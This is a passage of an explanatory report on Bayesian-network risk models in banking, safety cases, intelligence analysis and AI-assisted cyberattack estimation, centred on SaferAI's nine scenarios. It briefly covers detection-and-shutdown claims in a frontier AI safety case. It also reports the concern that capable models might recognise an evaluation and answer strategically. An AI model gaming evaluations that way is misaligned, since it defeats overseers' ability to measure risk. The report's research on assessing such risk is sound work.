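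The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), apply fixed percentages to a measure of a bank's business taken from its financial statements. This gives a basic amount of capital, which a multiplier then adjusts according to the bank's average past losses. For larger banks, the multiplier is 1 when 15 times the average yearly loss over the past ten years equals the basic amount. For example, a larger bank with a basic amount of €270 million and average losses of €18 million a year has a multiplier of 1 and must hold €270 million. If its average losses double, the multiplier rises to about 1.24 and the requirement to about €335 million.

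Anyone with the same accounts and loss records will get the same answer from the formula, but it captures little about the future. Installing much better fraud controls does not immediately lower a bank's capital requirement, and letting controls decay does not raise it until losses appear. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, in *Comments on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposal*, tested the 2016 version under hypothetical and realistic conditions and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk. The final rules also let national regulators set the multiplier to 1 for every bank. The Institute of Operational Risk objected that this would turn the requirement into a tax that grows with a bank's size.

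Banks also feared that the change would discourage investment in risk models. Another Risk.net article, *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, reported that they would instead use their models for Pillar 2, the part of the rules under which supervisors review a bank's own assessment of its risks. There, a model can inform discussion of weak controls without automatically setting the bank's minimum capital. Kelliher and colleagues similarly suggest that, for insurers, using loss data and scenarios in everyday risk management may be worth more than the resulting capital figure.

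### Stress tests and cyber losses

Riccardo Rebonato, a risk manager and academic, proposed another financial use of networks in his 2010 book *Coherent Stress Testing*. A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a specified crisis, such as a recession combined with a fall in house prices. Such tests often don't include the probability of the crisis, so managers can't tell how much weight to give the result. Past data may not help, because markets that normally move separately can fall together in a crisis. In Rebonato's approach, experts give rough probabilities and a network combines them consistently.

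Suppose an expert puts the probability of a recession next year at 5% and that of a housing crash at 2%, and thinks half of all recessions would bring a crash. These numbers are inconsistent because they imply a 2.5% probability of a recession and a crash together, which is higher than the 2% given for any crash. To avoid this in a network, the expert instead estimates the probability of a crash with a recession and without one. If those estimates are 50% and 1%, the overall probability of a crash is about 3.5%. The expert can accept that figure or revise one of the estimates. The final numbers will be consistent, though they may still be wrong.

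The other use concerns cyberattacks directly. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method for estimating what attacks will cost an organisation. It combines the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the loss from each success. The share that succeed depends on how the attackers' abilities compare with the strength of the defences. With 40 attempts a year, a 5% success rate and an average loss of $200,000, the expected cost is $400,000 a year. FAIR replaces these single numbers with ranges and usually calculates the result by Monte Carlo sampling.

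In 2020 Jiali Wang, Martin Neil and Norman Fenton rebuilt the model as a Bayesian network, FAIR-BN, which let them use more kinds of probability distribution and add causes that the standard version leaves out. Jackson and colleagues cite it as a bridge between traditional cyber risk management and networks for AI risk. Wang and her colleagues tested only the network's arithmetic, as the repeated calculations did for the Dutch aviation model. They compared its results with a very large simulation of the same FAIR model. The two agreed closely, and the network was more accurate than the standard FAIR calculation in some difficult cases.

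## Safety arguments and intelligence analysis: weighing evidence

The bank networks estimated how often losses occur and how large they are. Safety engineers and intelligence analysts have instead used Bayesian networks to judge how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. The result is a degree of belief in the claim, not an accident rate. Deciding whether an AI developer has made a good enough argument for releasing a model is a similar problem.

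### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016), traces the approach to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain then began to require operators to find the hazards themselves, control them and explain why the controls were adequate. It later extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas and to railways.

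The main claim of a safety argument, that the system is safe, usually rests on narrower claims, for example that the engineers have dealt with each hazard. These rest on evidence such as test results and fault trees. An analyst can turn such an argument into a Bayesian network by making each claim and piece of evidence a node.

### Two lines of evidence

Engineers often support an important claim with two different kinds of evidence, hoping that one will hold if the other is flawed. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to find out how much this helps. Their example is the claim that a software-based safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

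One line of evidence is testing, in which the system responds to thousands of simulated emergencies without a detected failure. This is weak evidence if the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each response was correct, misses failures. The other line is verification, which checks that the software does what its specification requires, for instance by mathematical proof. Even a proof is weak evidence of safety if the specification is wrong. The network therefore has nodes for the specification, the oracle, the system's failure rate, and the results of testing and verification.

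In one example, either line of evidence alone leaves a 12% probability that the claim is false, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two 12% probabilities, as if they were independent, would give 1.4%. That is too optimistic, because both already reflect the expert's initial belief that the system is probably good enough, and multiplying counts that belief twice.

Adding verification to the tests also helps much less if the specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together. In another example, each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time, and verification cuts the doubt from 6.6% to 3.2% by Littlewood and Wright's formula. If both are wrong 10% of the time, verification cuts the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

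### How a successful check can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which adding a second line of favourable evidence lowers confidence in the safety claim. The table shows one such case, with 10,006 tests and no failures.

| Evidence | Confidence that the system meets its target | Probability that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% | 3.9% |
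| Successful tests only | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Each result raises confidence on its own. But when the verification comes after the tests, confidence falls from 99.96% to 96.7%, and the doubt grows almost ninetyfold. The model's inputs explain why:

1. The expert is almost certain that the specification is right but thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the system is perfect.
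2. An imperfect system almost never passes verification against a correct specification, so a pass has a probability of only about 0.85% if the specification is right.
3. The model assumes that every system passes against a wrong specification. A pass is therefore about 118 times as probable if the specification is wrong, which raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to 3.9%.
4. If the specification is wrong, the system has only about a 12% chance of meeting its target. The oracle is then almost certainly wrong too, so the clean test record is no longer reassuring.

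Before the tests, a pass does more good than harm because it also rules out most of the ways a system built to a correct specification could be bad. After the tests, a pass does mainly harm because the tests have already ruled out nearly all of them.

Tests alone can also reduce confidence. In another of the paper's examples, confidence falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure, because the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%.

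This is correct reasoning from the stated assumptions. If every student in a difficult course gets full marks, the teacher has some reason to suspect the exam. Littlewood and Wright get the odd result because they assumed, to be cautious, that every system passes verification against a wrong specification. If only 1% of systems passed against a wrong specification, the successful verification would slightly raise confidence after the tests. They concede that some of their other inputs look unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts would ever hold beliefs that lead to such results.

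They found these cases by working out the network's formulas and searching through possible inputs. Someone who enters one set of numbers into standard software gets an answer and may not notice that a better test result would have lowered it. The three-node example in the first section cannot behave this way, because its table treats the evaluation's reliability as known. If the analyst added a node for whether the evaluation works at all, a long run of harmless results could count against the evaluation as well as in favour of the AI models.

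### The NASA counterexamples

Littlewood and Wright used their network to study arguments in general, but other researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in real safety cases. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods, five of them based on Bayesian networks. Most of the others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible.

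Graydon and Holloway found implausible answers from nine of the twelve methods, including three of the five that use networks. The other two network methods did not pass the test either, because one came without an example they could reproduce and the other's example did not lend itself to a fair counterexample.

One of the three failures concerns a method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. Their example argues that a system is safe because its two known hazards, A and B, have been eliminated. The analyst is 90% confident that this is true. The argument also needs the list of hazards to be reasonably complete, so the network has a node for completeness and another for whether missing information about hazards could be obtained. According to the probability table, the argument's premises are certainly adequate unless the list is incomplete and the missing information is obtainable. Even then, they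 are adequate with probability 0.8. The other inputs have no effect in this example, so the calculation reduces to

confidence in safety = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × m × i),

where m is the probability that missing information is obtainable and i is the probability that the list is incomplete. Graydon and Holloway changed only i.

| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
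|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

An engineer who was almost sure that the list had missed something would still be 86% confident that the system was safe. These published results follow only if m is 20%, but the NASA report lists it as 85%. With m at 85%, the engineer's confidence would be about 75%, which is less extreme but still hard to defend.

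The error comes from the 0.8 and from the rule that an incomplete list does no harm if the missing information is unobtainable. If an incomplete list made the whole argument worthless, the same network would give 0.09% in the last row. The method includes no step that would catch a faulty table like this one, and a full safety case could need hundreds of tables. Zhao and his colleagues had called their table "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss it, so a defender could reasonably blame the illustration rather than the method.

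Another counterexample concerns a network's structure. A network in the manual for the SERENE method has separate nodes for how often failures occur and how severe they are, both feeding into safety. Graydon and Holloway compared a system whose frequent failures are mild with one whose frequent failures are catastrophic. They chose the numbers so that both systems have the same frequencies and severities, paired differently. The second system's expected harm is far greater, but the network gives both systems the same result because it does not record which severity goes with which frequency.

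A method by Denney, Pai and Habli averages confidence, which can hide a serious weakness. In an invented example, a safety claim depends equally on 21 hazards, and the analyst is 95% confident that the engineers have dealt with each of the first 20 but only 5% confident about the last. The average is 91%, even though one uncontrolled hazard may be enough to cause a disaster.

Graydon and Holloway tried to make their tests fair. They reused the original weights and tables where possible, and researchers behind three of the methods, though none of the network methods, helped them reproduce the work. They argue that only studies of typical analysts and typical arguments could establish that their counterexamples are rare exceptions, as defenders of the methods might claim. They are also wary of preferring an imperfect number to none, because they worry that readers will trust the number more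 than an equally uncertain judgement in words.

A few counterexamples cannot show how often a method goes wrong in practice. The lack of supporting evidence is more damaging, since none of the five network methods came with an empirical test. The only empirical evidence for any of the twelve methods was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts, both for methods that do not use networks. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems that score higher later have fewer accidents.

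Few of the methods specified how to use the result. Nešić (2021) describes the usual idea, which is to accept a claim if the calculated belief exceeds a preset threshold. Without a threshold, an assessor can't tell whether 80% confidence is ample or far too low.

### Intelligence problems with and without a network

The best experimental evidence that Bayesian networks help people reason comes from intelligence analysis. After US agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the research arm of the US intelligence community paid four academic teams to develop better methods of analysis. One team created BARD, an online tool that small groups use to build a Bayesian network and write a report based on it. Members first work alone, then see and discuss one another's work, following a version of the Delphi method for anonymous group judgement.

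The research agency's own trial of the four methods failed because too many volunteers dropped out, so the BARD team ran a smaller trial with paid participants. Korb and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 198 people to work with BARD in 25 teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software and, if they wished, pen and paper. Most of the people using BARD first had about two hours of training.

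The participants solved three problems over five weeks. In one, as in the example of Sherlock Holmes's burglar alarm, they had to lower the probability of one cause after learning of another. Another, about a cyberattack, involved pieces of evidence that depended on one another, which people tend to count twice. Assessors gave points for correct probabilities and for the reasons a good report should mention.

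The BARD teams did better than the individuals on all three problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, an average BARD team would have beaten about 92% of individuals on the problem with the smallest difference and nearly 99% on the one with the largest.

Those differences combine the effects of the network, the teamwork, the training and the report templates. No teams worked without BARD, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. In an earlier study by the same researchers, everyone worked alone, and those with a version of BARD scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than those with a word processor. This suggests that the tool contributes a good deal by itself.

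The test problems also suited the method. Korb and colleagues had designed two of them to prompt reasoning errors that a network prevents. The problem descriptions supplied the probabilities, which let the researchers mark answers right or wrong but removed the hardest part of a real assessment. Most participants were not intelligence analysts, because the researchers recruited through a university and social media.

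Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which gives the right answer if people enter the right numbers. Their results support this comparison. People combine probabilities better with a network, and a few hours of training can be enough. The experiment did not test whether people would choose better probabilities when they had to come up with their own, such as the probability of an attack on a particular company.

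### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

AI developers have begun to consider safety cases for their own systems. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign probabilities to part of a safety case. They used a published template for arguing that an AI model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. A safety case could argue instead that the developer can control a dangerous model, or that the model can be trusted not to do harm.

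They focused on the claim that the developer could discover a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and they shut the model down within one more day. Each smaller claim rests on an assumption, and another assumption connects the three to the main claim, so there are seven probabilities.

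Barrett and colleagues did not use a Bayesian network for the calculation. They tried two simpler rules, one that multiplies the probabilities and one that adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. With their illustrative inputs, multiplication gave 20% confidence in the main claim and adding the doubts gave zero. To reach 95%, every part would need a probability p such that

p⁷ = 0.95, or p ≈ 0.993.

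Adding the doubts gives almost the same requirement. Barrett and colleagues consider 99.3% extremely hard to justify for any of these claims, and these claims are only a fragment of the case. If a full argument had 50 parts of this kind, each would need about 99.9%.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating the claims as independent. The same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so these steps may succeed or fail together. Suppose each of the seven claims has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all seven are true is about 70% if they are independent, but 95% if they are always either all true or all false. A Bayesian network can represent cases between these extremes, and Barrett and colleagues mention it as an option when the simple rules do not fit. However, a network requires more information, and an analyst who wanted a higher probability could get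 one by assuming a stronger connection between the claims.

They propose obtaining the probabilities through a Delphi procedure in which language models replace human experts. Others could repeat the procedure and read the reasons given for each number. The numbers could still be inaccurate, because models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes.

Barrett and colleagues recommend assessing confidence systematically as AI models become more dangerous, because looking for doubts improves the safety case even when the final number is not credible. They advise having outside reviewers look for flaws and checking the logic of the argument before calculating anything. They also repeat a warning from the creators of the method they used, who would reserve absolute probabilities mainly for less critical systems. They placed the AI models of early 2025 near the lower end of the scale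 of danger and expected more capable ones to need stronger kinds of argument. Numerical confidence would therefore be least reliable for the most dangerous systems, where regulators would most want it.

At the time, they knew of no standard guidelines for how AI developers should assess confidence, and they recommended that someone write some. They also described putting a probability in the claim itself. A developer could argue, for instance, that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated percentage. The safety case would then need an estimate of how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do, and evidence that the estimate is sound.

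## The SaferAI models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* in December 2025. Its researchers worked with outside security specialists to model nine types of cyberattack, then estimated how much more damage each type would do in a year if the attackers had help from AI. The study is probably the most developed use of Bayesian networks for frontier AI risk so far, but human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. A language model supplied the estimates for the other eight.

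### Nine scenarios and one formula

The researchers defined each scenario by its attacker, its target and its method. They rated attackers on five levels, from hobbyists to the best units of the most capable states, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. They favoured common, realistic attacks and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated yearly loss with the AI of late 2025 |
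|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher (the largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Organisations that hold sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
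| Criminal group of about ten | Small enterprise | Ransomware | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Large enterprise | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state cyber unit | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state cyber unit | Large electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Defence contractor | Espionage | Lower |

All nine models use the same formula:

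expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The loss is in US dollars and covers the whole world. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories. They assumed an attack succeeds only if every step in the model does. For each factor, they made a baseline estimate, which assumes AI gives attackers no real help, and further estimates for attackers with AI of different abilities.

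### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The human experts worked on a scenario about ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are groups of about ten people with around $1 million to spend. Their targets are firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

The two nodes at the top of the network represent an AI model's performance on two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each node's state is the hardest task the AI model can solve, and arrows run from the nodes to the factors in the formula.

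AI models can solve hard tasks while failing easier ones, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing the state. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five flaws. In their order of difficulty, from 1 (easiest) to 47 (hardest), the five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105 and those of the 15 easiest to 120. The researchers therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

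The human experts had considered only five tasks from each benchmark, so the researchers had to pick one of these five. On Cybench, they judged that the best AI could solve tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 45 minutes, but the nearest easier task the experts had seen took 11 minutes. On BountyBench, they chose a task that they rank 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, they should have chosen the third-easiest task instead under their rule.

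Once an analyst sets the two nodes, the computer samples a value for every factor and multiplies the values together. The table below shows the arithmetic using one value for each factor. The baseline figures for attackers, attempts and steps are the study's central estimates, while the damage figures and everything in the last column are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|
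| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 240 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 70% |
| Running malicious software | 50% | 60% |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70% | 75% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 68% |
| Locking the victim's systems | 80% | 82% |
| Obtaining payment | 30% | 31% |
| Damage per successful attack (invented) | $500,000 | $525,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$33 million** | **$82 million** |

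No factor rises by more than a fifth, but the loss is two and a half times as high because the factors are multiplied together. Small errors multiply too, so if an expert's estimates were 10% too high for every factor, the estimated loss would be more than twice what it should be.

The baseline figures are also uncertain. To estimate the number of groups, the researchers began with about 700 criminals and gangs who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people and that 40% of the groups attacked firms of the right size. Of those, they assumed that 40% both stole and locked data, and that 29% of the groups that did both got in through a software flaw. This leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Their sources for the share of groups that both stole and locked data gave figures from 30% to 96%, partly because the sources measured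 different things. The lowest figure would have produced 7 groups and the highest 22. The researchers' own range runs from 1 to 40.

The researchers calculated that a group of ten could make about 150 attempts a year. From records of past successful attacks, they estimated about 350. They settled on 200, which is more than their own estimate of a group's capacity. Public statistics were of little help because they count attempts so differently. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in a year, which would mean more than 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people the researchers thought were involved. Evidence on payments was no more helpful, since the average ransom ranged from about $5,000 to $330,000 depending on the source and the year.

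The network can calculate only in one direction. The experts estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. These estimates can be used to find the probability of a whole attack but, as the researchers acknowledge, not to answer other questions, such as how probable one step is given success in another. An analyst therefore can't enter an observed attack and reason back to its causes, the way Holmes did with the burglar alarm. The network's main advantages over an ordinary event tree with Monte Carlo sampling are that it displays the assumptions clearly and that other researchers could extend it.

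### Nine experts and fifty estimates

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A typical question asked how likely such a group would be to get into such a firm's network if it had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert had to answer 50 questions, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. Every answer consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, so each expert had to provide 200 numbers, along with their reasons. Forecasters with strong track records then led an online discussion, after which the experts answered all the questions again.

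This scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. At that rate, all nine would have cost about $90,000, a small sum for a leading AI company. The shortage of willing experts may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the expense.

The researchers had no outcomes to score the answers against, so they checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also reported more uncertainty. If eight experts think there would be about 15 groups of attackers and the ninth says 100, we might expect the ninth to give a wide range. For each expert, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, the measure used in the Dutch aviation model, between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts' stated uncertainty was almost unrelated to how far their guesses were from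 the average.

An expert with a low score may still be right. Someone who knows more than the others may have good reason to give a narrow range far from the average, and the whole group could be mistaken. But the ranges go directly into the network, where they represent the experts' uncertainty. If "lowest plausible value" means something different to each expert, the spread of the final result is hard to interpret.

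Some of the experts' answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, from the easiest to the hardest. The simulation draws equally from the nine experts' estimates, so one expert's mistake affects a ninth of the samples.

The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas a number of attackers has no upper limit. They also differed more when the benchmark task was harder. They disagreed about whether AI would bring in many new ransomware groups. Some argued that it would bring in few because the main barrier is gaining the trust of other criminals; one ransomware operation asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new groups to work without such connections.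 The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model good at programming would be any better at negotiating a ransom. Another team could investigate these questions even if it rejected all the numbers.

### A language model instead of experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They told it to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each time, they prompted it to work through a series of steps, from breaking down the benchmark task to checking its range of uncertainty. One human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

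The researchers also ran the language model on the small-enterprise ransomware scenario so that they could compare it with the nine people.

| | Human experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks considered | 5 from each benchmark | 10 from each benchmark |
| Rounds of estimates | 2 | 1, since a second did not help |
| Probabilities | | Within 6% of the experts on average, and never more than 15% away |
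| Quantities | | Up to 70% lower than the experts |
| Total risk as the AI solves harder tasks | Always rises | Sometimes falls |
| Uncertainty as the AI solves harder tasks | Grows | No clear pattern |

The close match on probabilities is only partly reassuring, because the quantities matter just as much in the formula. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In places, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the language model's.

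No one knows whether the language model's estimates or the human experts' were closer to the truth. The researchers note that the model's estimates resembled those of the more cautious experts, so it may have underestimated the risk in every scenario. But nine volunteers are not a reliable standard either, especially for quantities on which they disagreed widely.

The dips in total risk are clearer evidence of a fault. The prompt stated that the AI model could do the hardest task described and every easier one. A more capable AI could therefore still help an attacker with the easier tasks, so the estimated help should never fall as capability rises. The researchers suggest that the language model's estimates may have reflected how relevant each task seemed to the attack, or may have tracked difficulty more accurately than their own ranking.

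Jackson and colleagues report that some experts at their workshop were uneasy about using language models as estimators, although many wanted to test them because suitable people are so scarce. They describe some recent work as promising because language models' estimates correlated closely with those of human experts. But a high correlation does not show that the estimates are close to the experts', since estimates that were always a tenth of the experts' would correlate perfectly with them. Jackson and colleagues also cite research by Selby and others, who found that language models' estimates favour situations that are common in their training data and vary between models.

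Using a language model as the estimator also raises a concern about circularity, because it is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much AI helps attackers, and its own Cybench score helped to define what the best AI of the time could do. The researchers also used a language model to rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty. There is no sign that this biased the results in Claude's favour, but a mistaken belief about what such models can do could affect several parts of the calculation at once. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models might recognise an evaluation and answer strategically.

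### Results, and two that went the wrong way

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI model able to solve all the chosen benchmark tasks raised it much further. The researchers had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so a rise in most of them is not strong evidence about cybercrime in general.

The number of attackers had the largest effect in some scenarios, and the probability of success or the damage did in others. Attempts per attacker never had the largest effect, because the language model predicted that more attacks would draw more police attention. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

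Expected losses fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large enterprises and espionage against a defence contractor. The language model's rationale was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This could happen to a careless team, but a top state unit could stop using a tool that hindered it. The rationale included part of this objection.

The researchers give a second reason, which concerns averages. Many baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of a very high value, and such a range has an average well above its most likely value. The language model often replaced it with a narrower and more symmetrical one. For quantities, the study calculates the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

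average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline for the number of attackers has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, which gives an average of 23.5. To reflect AI attracting more attackers, the language model then raises the most likely value to 12, but it gives a range of only 6 to 18. The new average is 12, so the average number of attackers in the network falls by almost half, although the new estimate was meant to increase it.

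The two reductions are therefore probably an artefact of the estimation method. The same effect lowered individual factors in several scenarios where the total still rose, so the models may understate the increase there too. One remedy would be to ask estimators how many times higher each factor would be with AI, then multiply the whole baseline range by the answer. The high values would then stay in the calculation unless an estimator had a reason to remove them.

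The researchers warn that their results are illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. In 1979 the NRC gave similar advice about reactor studies. But the errors in these models would not cancel out when scenarios are compared, because they are larger where the baseline is more lopsided. The researchers had modelled ransomware attacks on both small and large firms to see whether AI would let criminals attack bigger targets, and found no clear sign that it would. However, the large-firm model is one of the two whose results moved in the wrong direction, so this finding may be due more to the estimator than to AI's actual effect on which firms criminals can attack.

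The most useful comparisons are probably those within the small-enterprise scenario, where people made the estimates. Gaining wider permissions was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network for attackers without AI, but spreading was the bigger obstacle for attackers with the AI of late 2025. A firm could use this kind of result to decide which defences to strengthen. The estimated loss depended much more on the BountyBench score than on the Cybench score. The experts may have found BountyBench's real flaws more informative than Cybench's puzzles, or the chosen BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

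### One question or fifty

A simpler alternative would be to show the experts a new AI model, tell them everything known about it, and ask them to estimate the expected yearly loss. The main argument for this is that a formula with fixed factors leaves out considerations that could change the answer completely. If attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them. If losses grow, firms will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Attackers may run out of easy targets or invent new kinds of attack, and defenders can use AI to find and fix their own flaws. An expert who gives a single overall estimate can consider all of this.

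If AI doubles the probability that an attack succeeds and the other factors stay the same, SaferAI's formula gives twice the loss. If higher profits also doubled the number of attackers, the loss would quadruple. If firms instead improved their defences until the success rate returned to its old level, and the number of attackers stayed the same, the loss would not change. The experts who estimated the number of attackers could have allowed for higher profits, but they would have had to work out the effect in their heads.

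Splitting an estimate into narrow questions can also hide disagreement. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. The organisers chose the formula, so the published range doesn't include any doubts the experts have about it.

SaferAI's researchers reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to think about. They point to studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 in which breaking a question into parts led to better estimates, though they accept that the studies are old and may not apply to AI risk. They also worry that experts who answer one broad question would each imagine a different scenario, so no one could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about the question. A single total also does not show which step of an attack AI makes easier, which defenders want to know.

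However, the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the gain from asking easier questions remains after they multiply the answers together. They think the models' biggest drawback is probably their fixed picture of attack and defence. They also accept that differing interpretations could be an advantage, because averaging over them may cover more possibilities than one agreed scenario does. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the others, but have lacked the time and money.

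The case for direct estimates is stronger when a regulator needs the total, for instance to compare it with a risk threshold, because a reaction by attackers or defenders that the formula omits could outweigh everything it includes. Decomposition is more useful for finding weak points. No one has tested which method gives the more accurate total for AI-assisted attacks. A fair test would randomly split a group of experts between the two methods and have both halves forecast a figure that will later be known, such as the total ransom payments reported for the following year.

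### Ageing benchmarks and missing checks

The researchers examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks before choosing Cybench and BountyBench. They required, among other things, that current AI models should not already be able to solve all the tasks, because the network needs scores that can still rise as models improve. The share of Cybench tasks left unsolved was shrinking quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55% that autumn. The tests were not identical, but if scores had continued to rise as fast as they did in 2025, an AI model would have solved every task by about the middle of 2026.

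Once two AI models can both solve a benchmark's hardest task, the network gives them the same estimate from that benchmark, even if one is far more dangerous. The best score on BountyBench in the study was 12.5%, which left more room to distinguish between models. But its public results did not cover newer AI models, so the researchers thought they were probably underestimating what the best AI could do. Jackson and colleagues list benchmark saturation among the concerns at their workshop, along with the risk that developers will tune AI models to the tests.

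A harder benchmark would help only for a while, and experts would have to make new estimates, because the existing ones refer to particular benchmark tasks. SaferAI thinks its reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the approach. Some experts saw little connection between the benchmark task they were shown and the attack step they had to estimate. SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, including realistic simulated networks, records of how AI models behave in tests, and reports of real incidents.

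SaferAI has not yet compared the models' results with real losses. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make such a check possible, because if a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures show no change, something needs review. This would be difficult for the ransomware scenario, which concerns about ten groups using one method against one size of firm. Public statistics don't separate these groups' attacks from all the others, and ransom payments vary greatly from year to year. The baseline will also become harder to check as more criminals use AI, because it will be harder to observe what attackers can do without it.

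Smaller checks are more practical. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single parts of a risk model with randomised trials, in which some novice hackers get an AI model and others do not. If an expert had predicted that AI would raise success at one step from 20% to 40%, a trial with 100 people in each group could easily distinguish that increase from no effect. The trial would not measure how many criminals will try or what a successful attack will cost, the quantities the experts disagreed about most. It also can't test AI models that do not exist yet.

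SaferAI has published the full baseline for the small-enterprise ransomware model and the code for the language-model estimators. It has said it will release all nine models. Other researchers could then replace an assumption they dispute, such as the number of ransomware groups, and see how much the result changes.

SaferAI has also begun to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident reports and databases of software flaws, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks. Experts would have to reason about attacks that have never happened, so estimates of how much AI helps would depend critically on their judgement. The paper recommends training them to judge their own uncertainty and including people who know biological weapons and biodefence,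 along with specialists who can interpret benchmark results. SaferAI found nine suitable people for its cyber scenario after asking 43, and the pool of experts on biological weapons is probably smaller.

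## The Berkeley proposal for AI cyber risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues' Berkeley white paper, published a month after SaferAI's work, is about the thresholds at which AI companies promise to take extra precautions. SaferAI's researchers had instead started from attacks and worked towards a yearly loss. Jackson and colleagues argue that the thresholds are too vague to enforce, and propose using Bayesian networks to measure how close an AI model is to crossing one. They explain how to build such a network and sketch one for phishing as an illustration, without estimating the risk.

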